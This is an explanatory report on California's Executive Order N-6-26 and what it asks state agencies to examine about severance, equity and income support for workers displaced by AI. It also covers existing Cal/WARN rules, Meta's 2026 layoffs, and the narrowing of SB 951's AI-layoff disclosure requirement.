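# Severance, income support and company stock for workers displaced by AI: what California's Executive Order N-6-26 asks the state to examine

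## What does a worker laid off in California receive today?

On May 21, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-6-26. It gave the state's Labor and Workforce Development Agency (LWDA) until November 17 to review the safety net for displaced workers, including severance pay and "stock or other forms of equity," as quoted by the law firm Duane Morris. The order puts no immediate requirements on private employers, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers.

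A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer cuts the position, not because of conduct or performance. Severance is money or other compensation, beyond wages already earned, that an employer gives because the job has ended. Beyond final wages, California law guarantees a displaced worker little more than advance notice, if the layoff is large enough, and unemployment insurance, if the worker qualifies. Anything more from the employer depends on what it has promised or chooses to offer.

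### At-will employment and severance

Employment in California is "at will" unless the employer and worker have agreed otherwise. Under section 2922 of the state's Labor Code, either party can end a job of no specified term "on notice to the other" (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024). Those words do not create a notice period. CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, the state chamber of commerce's guidance for employers, explains that without an agreement either side can end the relationship at any time, with or without notice.

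CalChamber also warns employers not to rely on at-will status alone, because it is no defense against most claims of discrimination, harassment, retaliation or wrongful termination. But these limits concern unlawful reasons, and an employer can generally cut a job because software can now do the work or because it wants to spend the salary on something else.

The employer also does not owe severance for the years already worked unless a union contract, a company policy manual or an individual employment contract fixes an amount in advance, according to Legal Aid at Work, a nonprofit that advises workers. Severance fixed in this way counts as wages, and the employer must pay it immediately on termination, whether or not the worker signs anything. Otherwise, the company decides whether to offer severance and how much, and it usually asks for a release of claims, meaning a promise not to sue,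 in return.

Part of what companies spend on severance buys a release, in which the worker gives up the right to sue over certain claims. According to Legal Aid at Work, a release can cover discrimination, wrongful termination and denial of family leave, including claims the worker does not yet know about. It cannot take away the right to apply for unemployment insurance or to receive wages that the employer clearly owes. California workers generally get at least five business days to consider the agreement, and workers aged 40 or over get at least 21 days if the release covers federal age discrimination claims. A worker with a strong legal claim may be able to bargain for more money, though the employer may treat a request for changes as a rejection of its first offer.

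### Notice of large layoffs: Cal/WARN

An employer's main legal duty in a large layoff is to warn people. California's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or Cal/WARN, applies alongside a federal law of nearly the same name and is stricter in several respects. The rules described below are those in force when Newsom signed the order.

The act covers an establishment that has 75 or more full-time and part-time employees, or had them at some point in the previous 12 months, according to the California Employment Development Department's guide for employers, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)*. (The department, usually called the EDD, is the part of LWDA that runs unemployment insurance and receives layoff notices.) Only people who have worked for the employer for at least six of the previous 12 months count as employees, under the definition in FindLaw's *California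 Code, Labor Code*.

A layoff of 50 or more employees within 30 days triggers California's act, whatever share of the workforce they make up. Closing a site or moving it 100 miles or more also triggers the act, even if few people work there. Federal law applies only to employers with 100 or more full-time employees, and it covers a layoff of 50 to 499 people only if they make up at least a third of the site's full-time workforce. Neither law covers an ordinary layoff of fewer than 50 people.

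If the act applies, the employer must give written notice 60 days before the layoff takes effect. The notice goes to

- the affected employees,
- the EDD,
- the local workforce development board, a body that helps laid-off people find work and training, and
- the chief elected official of each city and county where the layoff occurs.

The layoff notice must give the job titles, the number of people in each, the date of the first separation and whether the cut is permanent. Since the start of 2026 it must also describe CalFresh, the state's food assistance program, and state whether the employer plans to coordinate help for the workers through the local board, through someone else or not at all. The employer may lawfully choose not to coordinate any help, according to FindLaw's text of the section. Employers did not have to disclose whether AI was behind a layoff when the California Assembly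 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote *SB 951* (2026), its analysis of a bill that would require them to.

California law does not require notice for seasonal workers, for people hired for a single project in film, construction, logging, mining or similar industries, or when the cause is a physical calamity or act of war. An employer that was seeking new capital or business can sometimes close or relocate without notice, but this exemption does not cover mass layoffs. The EDD's comparison of the state and federal laws lists "unforeseeable business circumstances" as an exemption from the federal law only.

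An employer that fails to notify its employees owes each of them back pay for the period of the violation, at the worker's final rate or three-year average, whichever is higher, plus the value of lost benefits. That includes medical bills the company's health plan would have covered. The maximum is 60 days, or half the number of days the person worked for the employer if that is shorter. The second limit probably has little effect, because it affects only people employed for under 120 days, who would not normally meet the six-month definition of an employee.

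The employer can subtract wages it paid during the violation and any "voluntary and unconditional payments" it did not already owe, according to FindLaw's text of the back pay section. Severance that depends on a signed release presumably does not count as unconditional. An employer that fails to notify the EDD, the local board and the elected officials also faces a separate civil penalty of up to $500 a day. It avoids this penalty if it pays the workers what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff, according to FindLaw's text of the law. Workers, their representatives and local governments can sue, and the Labor Commissioner can investigate.

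Back pay under Cal/WARN is not severance. It compensates workers for missing notice, so an employer that gives the full 60 days owes none. Companies can also meet the notice requirement by keeping people on the payroll and sending them home, as Twitter did after its November 2022 layoffs. Fortune (2023) reported that Twitter cut off the workers' access to its internal systems, paid their regular salaries for 60 days because of the federal notice law, and then offered one month of base pay as severance. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had tweeted that they would get three months. The gap looks smaller if the notice wages are counted as severance, but the company had to provide the notice anyway.

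### Unemployment insurance, equity and vesting

Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost work a weekly benefit that replaces only part of their wages. The state runs the program and funds it with taxes on employers. According to Legal Aid at Work, workers who receive severance can usually still collect benefits, because the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) does not usually treat severance as a continuation of wages. But a worker who receives full pay during a notice period cannot collect benefits for those weeks, even if they have already stopped working.

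Equity means ownership in a company. Employees usually hold it as shares or as rights to receive shares later. Technology companies often use restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of future shares. These shares vest, or become the worker's own, on a schedule, for example in portions over four years. A worker who is laid off keeps the shares that have vested but usually loses the rest, unless the company's plan or a separation agreement provides otherwise.

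### One worker's layoff

Suppose a worker has spent eight years at a California company with 400 employees at one site, earns $1,500 a week and holds some unvested shares. The worker has no union and no individual contract, and the company has no severance policy. The company lays off 60 people on the same day, including this worker, and complies fully with Cal/WARN.

The worker gets a written notice and then 60 more days of salary and benefits. The salary for those days, about $12,900, is ordinary pay, and the company can ask for ordinary work in return. The worker keeps any shares that vest on day 45 but most likely loses shares due to vest on day 61. On the last day, the company pays final wages and owes nothing more, including severance. The worker can then claim unemployment insurance from the EDD and visit a public job center for help with a résumé, interviews or training.

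If the same company instead gives no notice and stops paying everyone that afternoon, it would owe this worker up to 60 days of back pay, again about $12,900 if one counts calendar days, plus lost benefits. The worker might have to sue to get it. The eight years of service make no difference in either case, and a colleague on the same wage with one year of service would be due the same amount. If the company had cut 45 jobs instead of 60, it could have owed no back pay at all.

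A modest severance policy would substantially increase what the worker receives. Legal Aid at Work gives one week's pay per year of service as an example of a typical term. At that rate, the worker would receive $12,000 on top of the notice wages.

### Meta, the unions and May 2026

The layoff in the news when Newsom signed the order came with terms far more generous than the legal minimum. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had told staff on April 23 that it would cut 10% of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people, on May 20 and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) described the aim as efficiency and offsetting the company's heavy spending on AI. Cutting jobs for those reasons is not quite the same as replacing workers with AI, although Meta was also moving more than 7,000 employees into AI-focused teams.

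Meta offered laid-off employees 16 weeks of pay plus two weeks for every completed year of service, "minus your notice period," according to the full text of its email, which NDTV published. NDTV's own summary of the package omits that deduction. The Miami Herald's *Meta to slash thousands more Bay Area jobs* counted 2,212 jobs in Menlo Park and 313 in Sunnyvale, and reported that Meta's California filings set July 22 as the date for the layoffs to take effect. Counted from May 20, the notice period is nine weeks. The worker with eight years' service and a $1,500 weekly wage would therefore receive $13,500 in notice pay, followed by 23 weeks of severance, or $34,500, rather than the full 32 weeks.

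Meta also offered to pay health insurance premiums for 18 months and provided three months of job-search help. Employees kept RSUs that vested on or before the termination date, but in the email, Meta offered nothing for RSUs due to vest later. By contrast, before Musk took over Twitter, its leadership had pledged to pay laid-off workers the cash value of equity due to vest within three months, according to Fortune.

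Employees had to sign a separation agreement to receive Meta's severance. Some had potential legal claims to lose by signing, since a release can waive discrimination and leave claims. In July, 26 of the people selected for layoffs sued Meta, alleging that it used AI systems and activity data to choose whom to lay off and that this disproportionately affected people on medical, parental or family leave. Meta responded that people, not AI, made the decisions. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reported that all 26 were still employed, waiting out their notice.

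Severance terms vary by company. Microsoft reportedly offered up to 39 weeks of base pay (Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft's severance package hits up to 39 weeks of base pay*). Large technology companies are a poor guide to what a warehouse or call center would offer, and California law doesn't require them to match each other's terms. Meta had explored cutting some teams by as much as 60%, but it dropped a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents performed worse than expected, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026).

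Newsom signed the order the day after Meta's emails went out, but it does not appear to have been a response to them. Meta had announced its plan four weeks earlier, and the announcement from the governor's office, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), does not mention the company. Unions had been pressing Newsom for longer. In February, CalMatters reported, the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, joined California labor leaders and others from early Democratic primary states in pledging to withhold support from a Newsom presidential campaign in 2028 unless he acted to protect workers from AI. They objected in part to his veto the previous fall of a bill to stop employers from firing or disciplining people solely on an automated system's decision. The state Senate passed a new version two days before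 he signed the order.

CalMatters described Newsom's run for president as forthcoming, and the Miami Herald noted that he had recently talked about resentment of AI driving future elections. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the order but told CalMatters that "it's not enough to just study the issue." Anica Walls, president of SEIU Local 1000, a state workers' union, was glad that Newsom was "finally acknowledging" the impact of AI, and added that state workers were already complaining that AI tools made mistakes and created more work for them.

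## What does the executive order ask for, and what has come of it?

Lorena Gonzalez complained that it is not enough to study the issue, and the order California Governor Newsom signed does mainly call for study. Most of the 14 numbered paragraphs in *Executive Order N-6-26* tell state agencies to review, evaluate or recommend something. Severance and stock come up once, in the third paragraph, as subjects for a review. The order sets no amount of severance, proposes no bill and provides no money.

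### The review of support for displaced workers

Paragraph 3 gives LWDA 180 days to complete four tasks, labeled (a) to (d). For (a), it must review "policies and practices" that support displaced workers and send the results to the governor. The review must cover severance and other compensation "such as stock or other forms of equity," as well as temporary subsidized employment, in which the government pays some or all of a worker's wages. The order gives "CalWORKs/JobsNOW" as an example of subsidized employment. CalWORKs is California's cash aid program for low-income families with children, and JobsNOW is a San Francisco program that places people in subsidized jobs.

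Because the order covers "practices," LWDA can examine what companies already offer voluntarily, such as Meta's severance package, as well as laws. The agency must submit "any recommendations for incorporating such policies or strengthening existing programs," so it could comply without recommending anything. Paragraph 2, by contrast, requires LWDA to give the governor recommendations for revising Cal/WARN. Newsom also did not specify how the state would "incorporate" severance or stock. LWDA could suggest a law that binds every large employer, a condition for companies that receive state money, or a voluntary model policy.

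The reference to stock is just as open to interpretation. It could mean new shares for people who lose their jobs, or faster vesting of shares their company has already promised them. Faster vesting would mainly help people at technology companies, since few warehouse or call center workers probably hold unvested shares. LWDA must also compare California with other countries, but only "to the extent practicable."

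Paragraph 3 doesn't mention AI. The order's preamble makes clear that AI prompted it, but the review covers displaced workers in general, including both a translator whose employer switches to software and a cashier whose store closes because of high rent. If LWDA recommended severance for all displaced workers, nobody would have to prove that AI caused a particular layoff, whereas a recommendation limited to AI would need some test of the cause.

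The other three tasks rely on existing programs. Task (b) is a plan to bring more people into Work Sharing, which pays part of an unemployment benefit to workers whose employer cuts their hours instead of laying them off. For example, if a company needs 20% less labor and moves everyone from a five-day week to four days, the program replaces some of the lost pay and nobody loses a job. The preamble calls the state's programs of this kind "currently underutilized." LWDA's plan has to raise "awareness of and enrollment in" them, but it does not have to propose larger payments.

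Under task (c), LWDA must find and promote community service openings for people who have been out of work for a long time or whose jobs face disruption. It must do this partly through California Volunteers, the state's service office. It must also explore expanding the California Service Corps so that people gain work experience relevant to a later career. Unlike the other tasks, this one does not end with a document for the governor, so outsiders will have difficulty telling whether LWDA has done it.

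Under (d), LWDA must recommend better ways to connect unemployed workers with training, including through Workforce Pell Grants, federal grants for short job-training courses. The order also has EDD write an "AI playbook" to help local workforce boards support people in occupations exposed to AI.

Only task (a) deals with what private employers pay the people they lay off. LWDA also has the least to build on for this task, because California has programs for shared work, service and training but no general severance law.

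### Deadlines and legal force

The order gives some deadlines as dates and others as a number of days from May 21. The 90-day deadline fell on August 19, according to Duane Morris, and the 180-day deadline fell on November 17.

| Due | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| August 19, 2026 | LWDA, the governor's business office (GO-Biz) and the Department of Finance | Review of research on how AI and other technologies affect jobs, including early warning signs |
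| August 19, 2026 | EDD | Dashboard of AI's impact on employment |
| October 15, 2026 | LWDA | Review of how collective bargaining deals with new technology |
| October 15, 2026 | LWDA | Review of job training programs |
| October 15, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Options for encouraging AI that serves the public good |
| November 17, 2026 | LWDA | Recommendations for revising Cal/WARN |
| November 17, 2026 | LWDA | The four tasks on support for displaced workers |
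| Twice a year through 2027 | EDD | Summary of what businesses report about technology and hiring |
| No date | GO-Biz | Evaluation of ways to expand worker ownership |

These duties fall on agencies that answer to the governor. Newsom only "requested" action from universities and colleges, and the order contains no commands to private companies.

The last paragraph of the order rules out lawsuits based on it. Newsom wrote that it creates no rights or benefits "enforceable at law or in equity" against the state, its agencies "or any other person." ("Equity" here means legal remedies such as court orders, not stock.) A laid-off worker therefore cannot use the order to claim severance from an employer, and a union cannot use it to sue LWDA over a late review. In practice, it is up to the governor to hold the agencies to their deadlines.

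LWDA must also submit its review to the governor, but it does not have to publish the review or send it to the Legislature. It could therefore meet its deadline without anyone outside the administration seeing the result.

### How the press release and news coverage differ from the order

Much of the confusion about the order started with the governor's announcement. On the day of the signing, Governor Gavin Newsom's office wrote that the order directs the state to explore "severance standards" and "universal basic capital concepts," but neither phrase is in the order.

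LWDA's task is to review policies and practices and make any recommendations it has. The release describes the review in nearly the same words as the order in its later list of directives, but a reader who stopped after the second paragraph would expect a severance standard, which sounds like a minimum that employers would have to meet.

The order does not direct any agency to study universal basic capital, the idea that everyone should own income-producing assets, such as a stake in a public investment fund. Its preamble mentions "universal access to capital," but only in connection with CalKIDS, an existing program that puts up to $1,500 into a college and career savings account for each child. The governor's office may have had paragraph 10 in mind when it wrote the release, but that paragraph is about employee-owned companies, which give capital to their workers and not to everyone.

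The two documents also differ on unions. The order requires LWDA to consult labor organizations and employer groups about how collective bargaining is handling new technology. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom describes this as a task to "identify ways the collective bargaining process has delivered positive outcomes for workers," which assumes that bargaining has helped workers.

Some lawyers and reporters added errors of their own:

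- Littler, a law firm that represents employers, lists "required severance" among the order's "mitigation obligations." No such obligation exists, and Littler's next sentence correctly describes the order as directing public bodies to monitor and explore.
- Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* describes a directive "requiring biannual employer reporting" on AI's role in hiring. The reporting duty is EDD's. The department must summarize feedback from businesses, but the order does not oblige any business to give it.
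- Russell (2026), in *Gavin Newsom orders California to plan for aid to workers*, wrote that EDD would report on how businesses are "using AI to make hiring or other workforce decisions." That would cover software that screens job applicants. The order is about whether adopting technology leads companies to hire fewer people or cut jobs.

The Ukrainian outlet Minfin went further, reporting that companies could be required to give displaced workers a share of their stock.

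The order does not include universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone), though SiliconANGLE (2026) discussed it in its coverage, noting that the U.K., Japan and South Korea were studying the idea and that Elon Musk supports it. The order also does not call for larger or longer unemployment benefits. The phrase "employment insurance," which appears in both the order and the release, is easy to misread as unemployment insurance, but the order's only example is Work Sharing.

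### What the state has delivered

The dashboard came early. The Governor of California (2026) announced an unemployment tracker on June 25, almost eight weeks before it was due.

Web and news searches on December 6, 2026, nearly three weeks after the deadline, found no published LWDA safety-net review under the order, and therefore no recommendation on severance, stock or other equity. The searches could have missed a document that an agency posted on its own website without an announcement. LWDA may also have missed the deadline, or given Newsom a review that he has chosen not to release.

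The state published a major AI report the day after the deadline, but under a different order. Newsom had convened experts in September to recommend updates to California's AI safety laws. Their proposals include mandatory independent testing of AI models, emergency power to shut down dangerous ones and limits on AI that designs its own successors, according to the governor's release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals concern AI safety and would not give displaced workers any money.

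On AI safety, Newsom's administration went from an order to a published report in about two months, with a list of outside advisers and a press release. It had six months for the review of severance and stock. This suggests to us that by November the governor was putting more public effort into AI safety than into support for people who lose their jobs, though it doesn't indicate what LWDA concluded.

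### What residents told the state

Under paragraph 14 of the order, the agencies must also work the findings of Engaged California into all of their tasks "to the extent practicable." Engaged California is a state program that collects residents' views through questionnaires and discussions. In its first round, participants helped produce 19 recommendations on recovery from the Los Angeles fires. A second round drew more than 2,500 ideas from over 1,450 state employees, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026).

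The round on AI was the first open to the whole state. Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) lists the questionnaire as open from May 7 to July 2, with small group discussions afterward. The Office of Data and Innovation, which runs the program, promised in its invitation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*, that this was "not just another comment box that disappears into the void."

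Newsom announced the report on October 13. Three themes drew the most support, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026):

- making AI companies answer for the damage they do,
- limiting what AI's demand for resources costs residents and the environment, and
- rules on safe uses of AI.

Severance, stock and income support are not among the leading themes, which is surprising for an exercise that began with questions about work. Accountability for harm could perhaps include layoffs, but the comments Newsroom America describes are about data centers, bias testing and access to companies' "black box." Participants may still have raised layoffs without making them a leading theme. The questionnaire was open to anyone who chose to answer, so strong support among participants does not necessarily mean strong support among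 Californians.

The timing limited how much the agencies could use the report. It came out almost two months after the research review was due and two days before the October deadlines. LWDA had five weeks to use it in the safety-net review, unless the program's staff shared results earlier.

### Unions and employers' lawyers

Gonzalez and Anica Walls of SEIU Local 1000 had both welcomed the order in May but made clear they wanted more. Unions got some of what they wanted on September 30, the last day for Newsom to act on the year's bills. He signed four that Gonzalez praised, including SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Gonzalez said that workers had demanded state regulation of AI in the workplace and that "today, we see that begin to happen."

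Labor leaders had asked for eight AI bills. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* that Newsom passed over several, including two to protect health care workers, though some decisions were still to come that evening. The worker protections the governor's office announced that day did not include severance or stock.

Newsom signed SB 951, the bill on layoff notices, seven weeks before LWDA's recommendations on Cal/WARN were due, although a governor who has ordered a study can tell lawmakers to wait for its findings. For severance, the order's timetable does create a delay. Johnson described the session that ended in August as Newsom's last scheduled one, so any recommendation that arrived in November came too late for an ordinary bill that Newsom could sign.

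Law firms mostly advised companies to watch and prepare. A&O Shearman's *California governor executive order mandates review of labor policies* calls the order the most comprehensive state-level executive action so far on job losses from AI. The firm sees "potentially significant regulatory changes ahead" and expects closer scrutiny of workplace changes that involve AI. SB 951 has since partly confirmed this prediction.

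The law firm Reed Smith picked out four directives as the most likely to shape future legislation: the Cal/WARN review, the reports on hiring, the review of collective bargaining and the possible redirection of AI companies' revenue toward the public good. It left out the review of severance and stock, perhaps because it judged that a change to an existing notice law was more likely than a new duty to pay.

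Others questioned the emphasis on job losses. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, welcomed the forward planning but told SiliconANGLE that the larger opportunity was for AI to change how people work rather than replace them.

### Newsom's successor

Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former California attorney general, won the governor's race and will take office in January 2027 (Austin, 2026, *Democrat Xavier Becerra wins California governor’s race, defeating Republican Steve Hilton*). He can keep, change or withdraw the order. If it stays in force, EDD's reports on technology and hiring will continue through his first year.

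Becerra made few policy commitments during the campaign and will immediately face wildfire costs and health care cuts, according to CalMatters' *Xavier Becerra is California's next governor* (2026). His campaign did publish an AI platform, *Artificial Intelligence*, which includes the line "Displacement without support is abandonment" and a promise that workers will share in the gains from the technology. It does not mention severance, company stock or Newsom's order.

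Becerra's specific promises are closer to the order's provisions on data and training. Becerra would have the state continuously track AI's effects on wages and jobs, and would work with the Legislature, public education and industry on training programs for people whose roles change. Becerra also promised "real, reachable transition support, not plans that exist only on paper," but did not say whether it would include money. If the data showed a need, Becerra would consider "broader policy intervention," and the campaign named tax, spending and regulation as areas the government should be ready to adjust.

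Governor-elect Becerra's clearest commitment on AI since the election has been about safety. After the November safety report, he pledged to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). Safety is also Newsom's priority for his remaining weeks in office. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on December 2 that Newsom was planning another executive order, this one to help agencies put new AI safety rules into effect faster.

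Newsom could still publish the safety-net review before leaving office. Otherwise, Becerra will decide whether to publish it and whether to ask the Legislature for a bill on severance or stock.

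## How would the state decide that a job was lost to AI?

If California offered severance or stock only to people displaced by AI, it would need a rule for identifying them, and an employer, a state agency or a court would have to apply that rule to each layoff. The state already has a rule of this kind, though no payment depends on it. SB 951, a law on layoff notices that Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires employers to disclose certain facts when AI causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part." Legislators tried three versions of that test between April and July, and the final one leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

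### Tasks, motives and missing jobs

AI often takes over tasks rather than whole jobs. Suppose ten people process insurance claims, and new software does 30% of each person's work. The company lays off three of them and divides the remaining work among the other seven. The software cannot do everything that any of the three did, and the company may have picked them because they made more errors or had worked there for less time. The three would probably still be employed if the company had not bought the software.

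Companies also tend to have several reasons for a layoff. When Jack Dorsey cut about 40% of the staff at Block, a payments company, he credited AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams," in a post quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee also lists Oracle, which laid off about 30,000 people to fund AI infrastructure. Those people lost their jobs to AI in one sense, but AI did not necessarily take over their work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in a statement reported by CBS News that the money for roles cut at technology companies is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the individual jobs.

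Some companies cut jobs before AI can do the work. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune (2026) that companies described in headlines as cutting jobs because of AI say only that they expect AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," Cappelli said. If the software then fails and the company hires new people, it is debatable whether AI or a manager's mistaken forecast caused the original layoff.

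Jobs that companies never fill are the hardest losses to trace. In a February 2026 survey of nearly 1,000 business leaders by the résumé site Resume.org, 21% said their companies had frozen entry-level hiring because of AI, according to TechIntelPro. A hiring freeze produces no layoff notice or severance agreement, and nobody can identify the graduate who would have got the job.

### How SB 951 changed

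State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced the bill in February, with the California Federation of Labor Unions as its sponsor. The bill became much narrower over the next seven months.

| Version | Notice | Smallest layoff covered | Role of AI | Notice of hiring freezes | First bid on other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 90 days | 25 workers, or 25% of the workforce if that is fewer | Whole or primary cause | Yes | Yes |
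| June 22 | 60 days | 50 workers | Whole cause | Yes | Yes |
| Committee amendments, July 1 | 60 days | 50 workers | Whole cause or a substantial part of it | Yes | No |
| Signed law | 60 days | 50 workers | Whole cause or a substantial part of it | No | No |

The April version would have given workers protections as well as information. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, companies with more than 100 workers could not have discharged an affected worker during the 90 days without "reasonable and substantiated cause," and would have had to give affected workers the first bid on other open positions. Every covered employer would have had to name the AI system and its vendor, and explain why it adopted the system.

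Amendments in May cut the notice period to 60 days but kept the threshold at 25 workers, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment. LegiScan's *CA SB951* shows that the Senate passed that version on May 20, the day before Newsom signed his order. The threshold rose to 50 workers on June 22.

By then the bill applied only to layoffs caused "in whole" by AI, so it would have covered almost none. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, said that AI being the whole cause of a layoff was "a fact that is nearly impossible to establish." It pointed to New York, which began asking employers about AI in layoff notices in 2025. Employers there had since filed more than 160 notices and attributed none of the layoffs solely to AI.

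The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that businesses are complicated and that no layoff was likely to be due to AI alone. The business group saw this as a reason to drop the test, but the committee widened it to include layoffs caused "in substantial part" by AI. Reyes accepted the change.

The committee also moved the layoff provisions into Cal/WARN. The June version had covered independent contractors and public agencies, which Cal/WARN generally does not, so a community college district could have owed one kind of notice to its contractors and another to its employees. Public employers objected that a right to bid on other jobs would conflict with civil service rules on examinations, seniority and rehiring, and the committee left that right out of its rewrite.

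The bill still included the requirement to report hiring freezes after the July hearing, but later amendments removed it. The Assembly passed the final bill on August 31 by 56 votes to 15.

### What the signed law requires

Under SB 951, an employer that already owes a Cal/WARN notice must add four things if AI or other automated technology caused the layoff, relocation or closure in whole or in substantial part:

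- the number of layoffs substantially due to the technology, with the occupations and work locations,
- the job functions that the technology will take over,
- the category or type of technology, and
- the statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top.

The EDD must publish a summary of these notices and post statewide figures every quarter. Employers do not have to name the company that sold them the system, although the July version would have required it.

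The law replaced the proposed hiring-freeze notice with a study of how AI affects hiring, which the EDD must report to the Legislature by January 1, 2028. The report has to include only "one or more" of four listed topics, one of which is recommendations for a future hiring-freeze notice, so the EDD could summarize existing research and recommend nothing.

SB 951 sets no start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California bills signed in 2026. But *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gives July 2027. According to *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026), that is the start date of SB 947, a different law signed the same day that bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline people.

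The new law does not change Cal/WARN's coverage thresholds, 60-day notice period or penalties, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes. Workers who receive notice of an AI layoff get no extra money or time.

The law also does not define "substantial part." Suppose a company lays off 60 people and software has replaced 20 of them. One employer could consider a third of the layoff a substantial part and disclose it, while another could decide that the layoff was mainly about falling sales and not disclose it. Oracle's reason for its layoffs would probably not count, because the law refers to technology "replacing or automating employment positions," not to spending on technology. A supermarket that replaced 50 cashiers with self-checkout machines could be covered even if the machines used no AI.

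The employer is the first to judge whether a job was lost to AI, and it risks little by leaving AI out of its notice. SB 951 adds no specific penalty for a notice that arrives on time but omits the cause. A court might treat such a notice as defective and award back pay, but the text is unclear on this.

### The case for and against disclosure

The labor federation argued mainly that the state needed data. Its letter to the committee called displaced workers "the canaries in the coal mine of AI" and described the bill as a small but crucial first step. It argued that notices to the state would let legislators and researchers see which occupations were losing jobs before the losses became widespread. The federation also wanted displaced workers to have the right to bid on other jobs, which would have helped them directly. It did not get that provision, but it still declared victory when Newsom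 signed the bill (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026).

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the bill was premature because new mandates would preempt the review of Cal/WARN that Newsom's order had set up. This objection was stronger against the bill's earlier versions than against the signed law, which mostly adds information to a notice employers already have to send. The Chamber also cited compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

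The Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected that the bill placed burdens on AI layoffs that "do not exist for economically driven layoffs of the same size." Under the signed law, the extra burden is a few paragraphs in a notice. The objection would matter more for a severance requirement limited to AI layoffs, because two companies could cut the same number of similar jobs and only one would have to pay severance.

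### What employers say about AI

Much of the public debate relies on figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reasons employers give. Giella reported that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in 2026 through November, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cautions that the count is not an independent measure of what drove each cut.

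AI's share of announced job cuts grew faster than the number of cuts attributed to AI, because cuts for other reasons fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put total cuts through November at 692,510, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. More than half of that drop came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92%. AI-attributed cuts rose to 2.6 times the previous year's number, while AI's share of all cuts more than quadrupled.

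The monthly figures are also uneven. Companies attributed 28% of November's 75,321 cuts, or about 21,000, to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The total for August, September and October combined was about 8,600. A few large announcements can easily change a month's total, and some of them describe plans for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

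Employers can have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. In *The Great Turnover*, a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because stakeholders respond better to it than to financial constraints. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles, while 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires and 45% reported little or no effect on staffing. The survey relies on managers' own accounts, and those who emphasize AI are not necessarily inventing it as a reason. Still, the results fit a January argument by Oxford Economics, an economic research firm, that blaming AI is largely an investor-relations move, as NewsNation reported.

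Employers seem much less willing to name AI when they write to a government agency. Giella found that no employer had cited AI in a New York layoff notice in the year after the state added the question. Employment attorney Michael Goldfarb told her that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." The New York notices and Challenger's national count cover different sets of layoffs, so comparing them does not directly test employers' honesty. But the gap between zero and Challenger's 21% is hard to explain unless companies are overstating AI's role to investors, understating it to the state, or both.

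Workers often don't get a clear answer either. Resume Genius, another résumé site, surveyed 1,000 US workers laid off within the past two years. CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) reported that 22% said their employer had confirmed that AI or automation contributed to their layoff, and another 31% only suspected it.

### What unemployment claims show

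The California AI-Unemployment Tracker, the dashboard that Newsom's order called for, uses unemployment insurance claims, so it does not depend on employers' explanations. Researchers at the California Policy Lab, a University of California research center, assess how exposed each claimant's former occupation is to AI. They use two measures: whether AI could do the occupation's tasks or greatly speed them up, and how often people already use AI for those tasks.

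California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment insurance claims from occupations highly exposed to AI between the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and May 2026. However, among people with a master's degree or doctorate in those occupations, claims rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to between 16,000 and 22,000 a month since mid-2023. Claims from exposed occupations also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed high, but in the information sector they recently returned to their earlier level.

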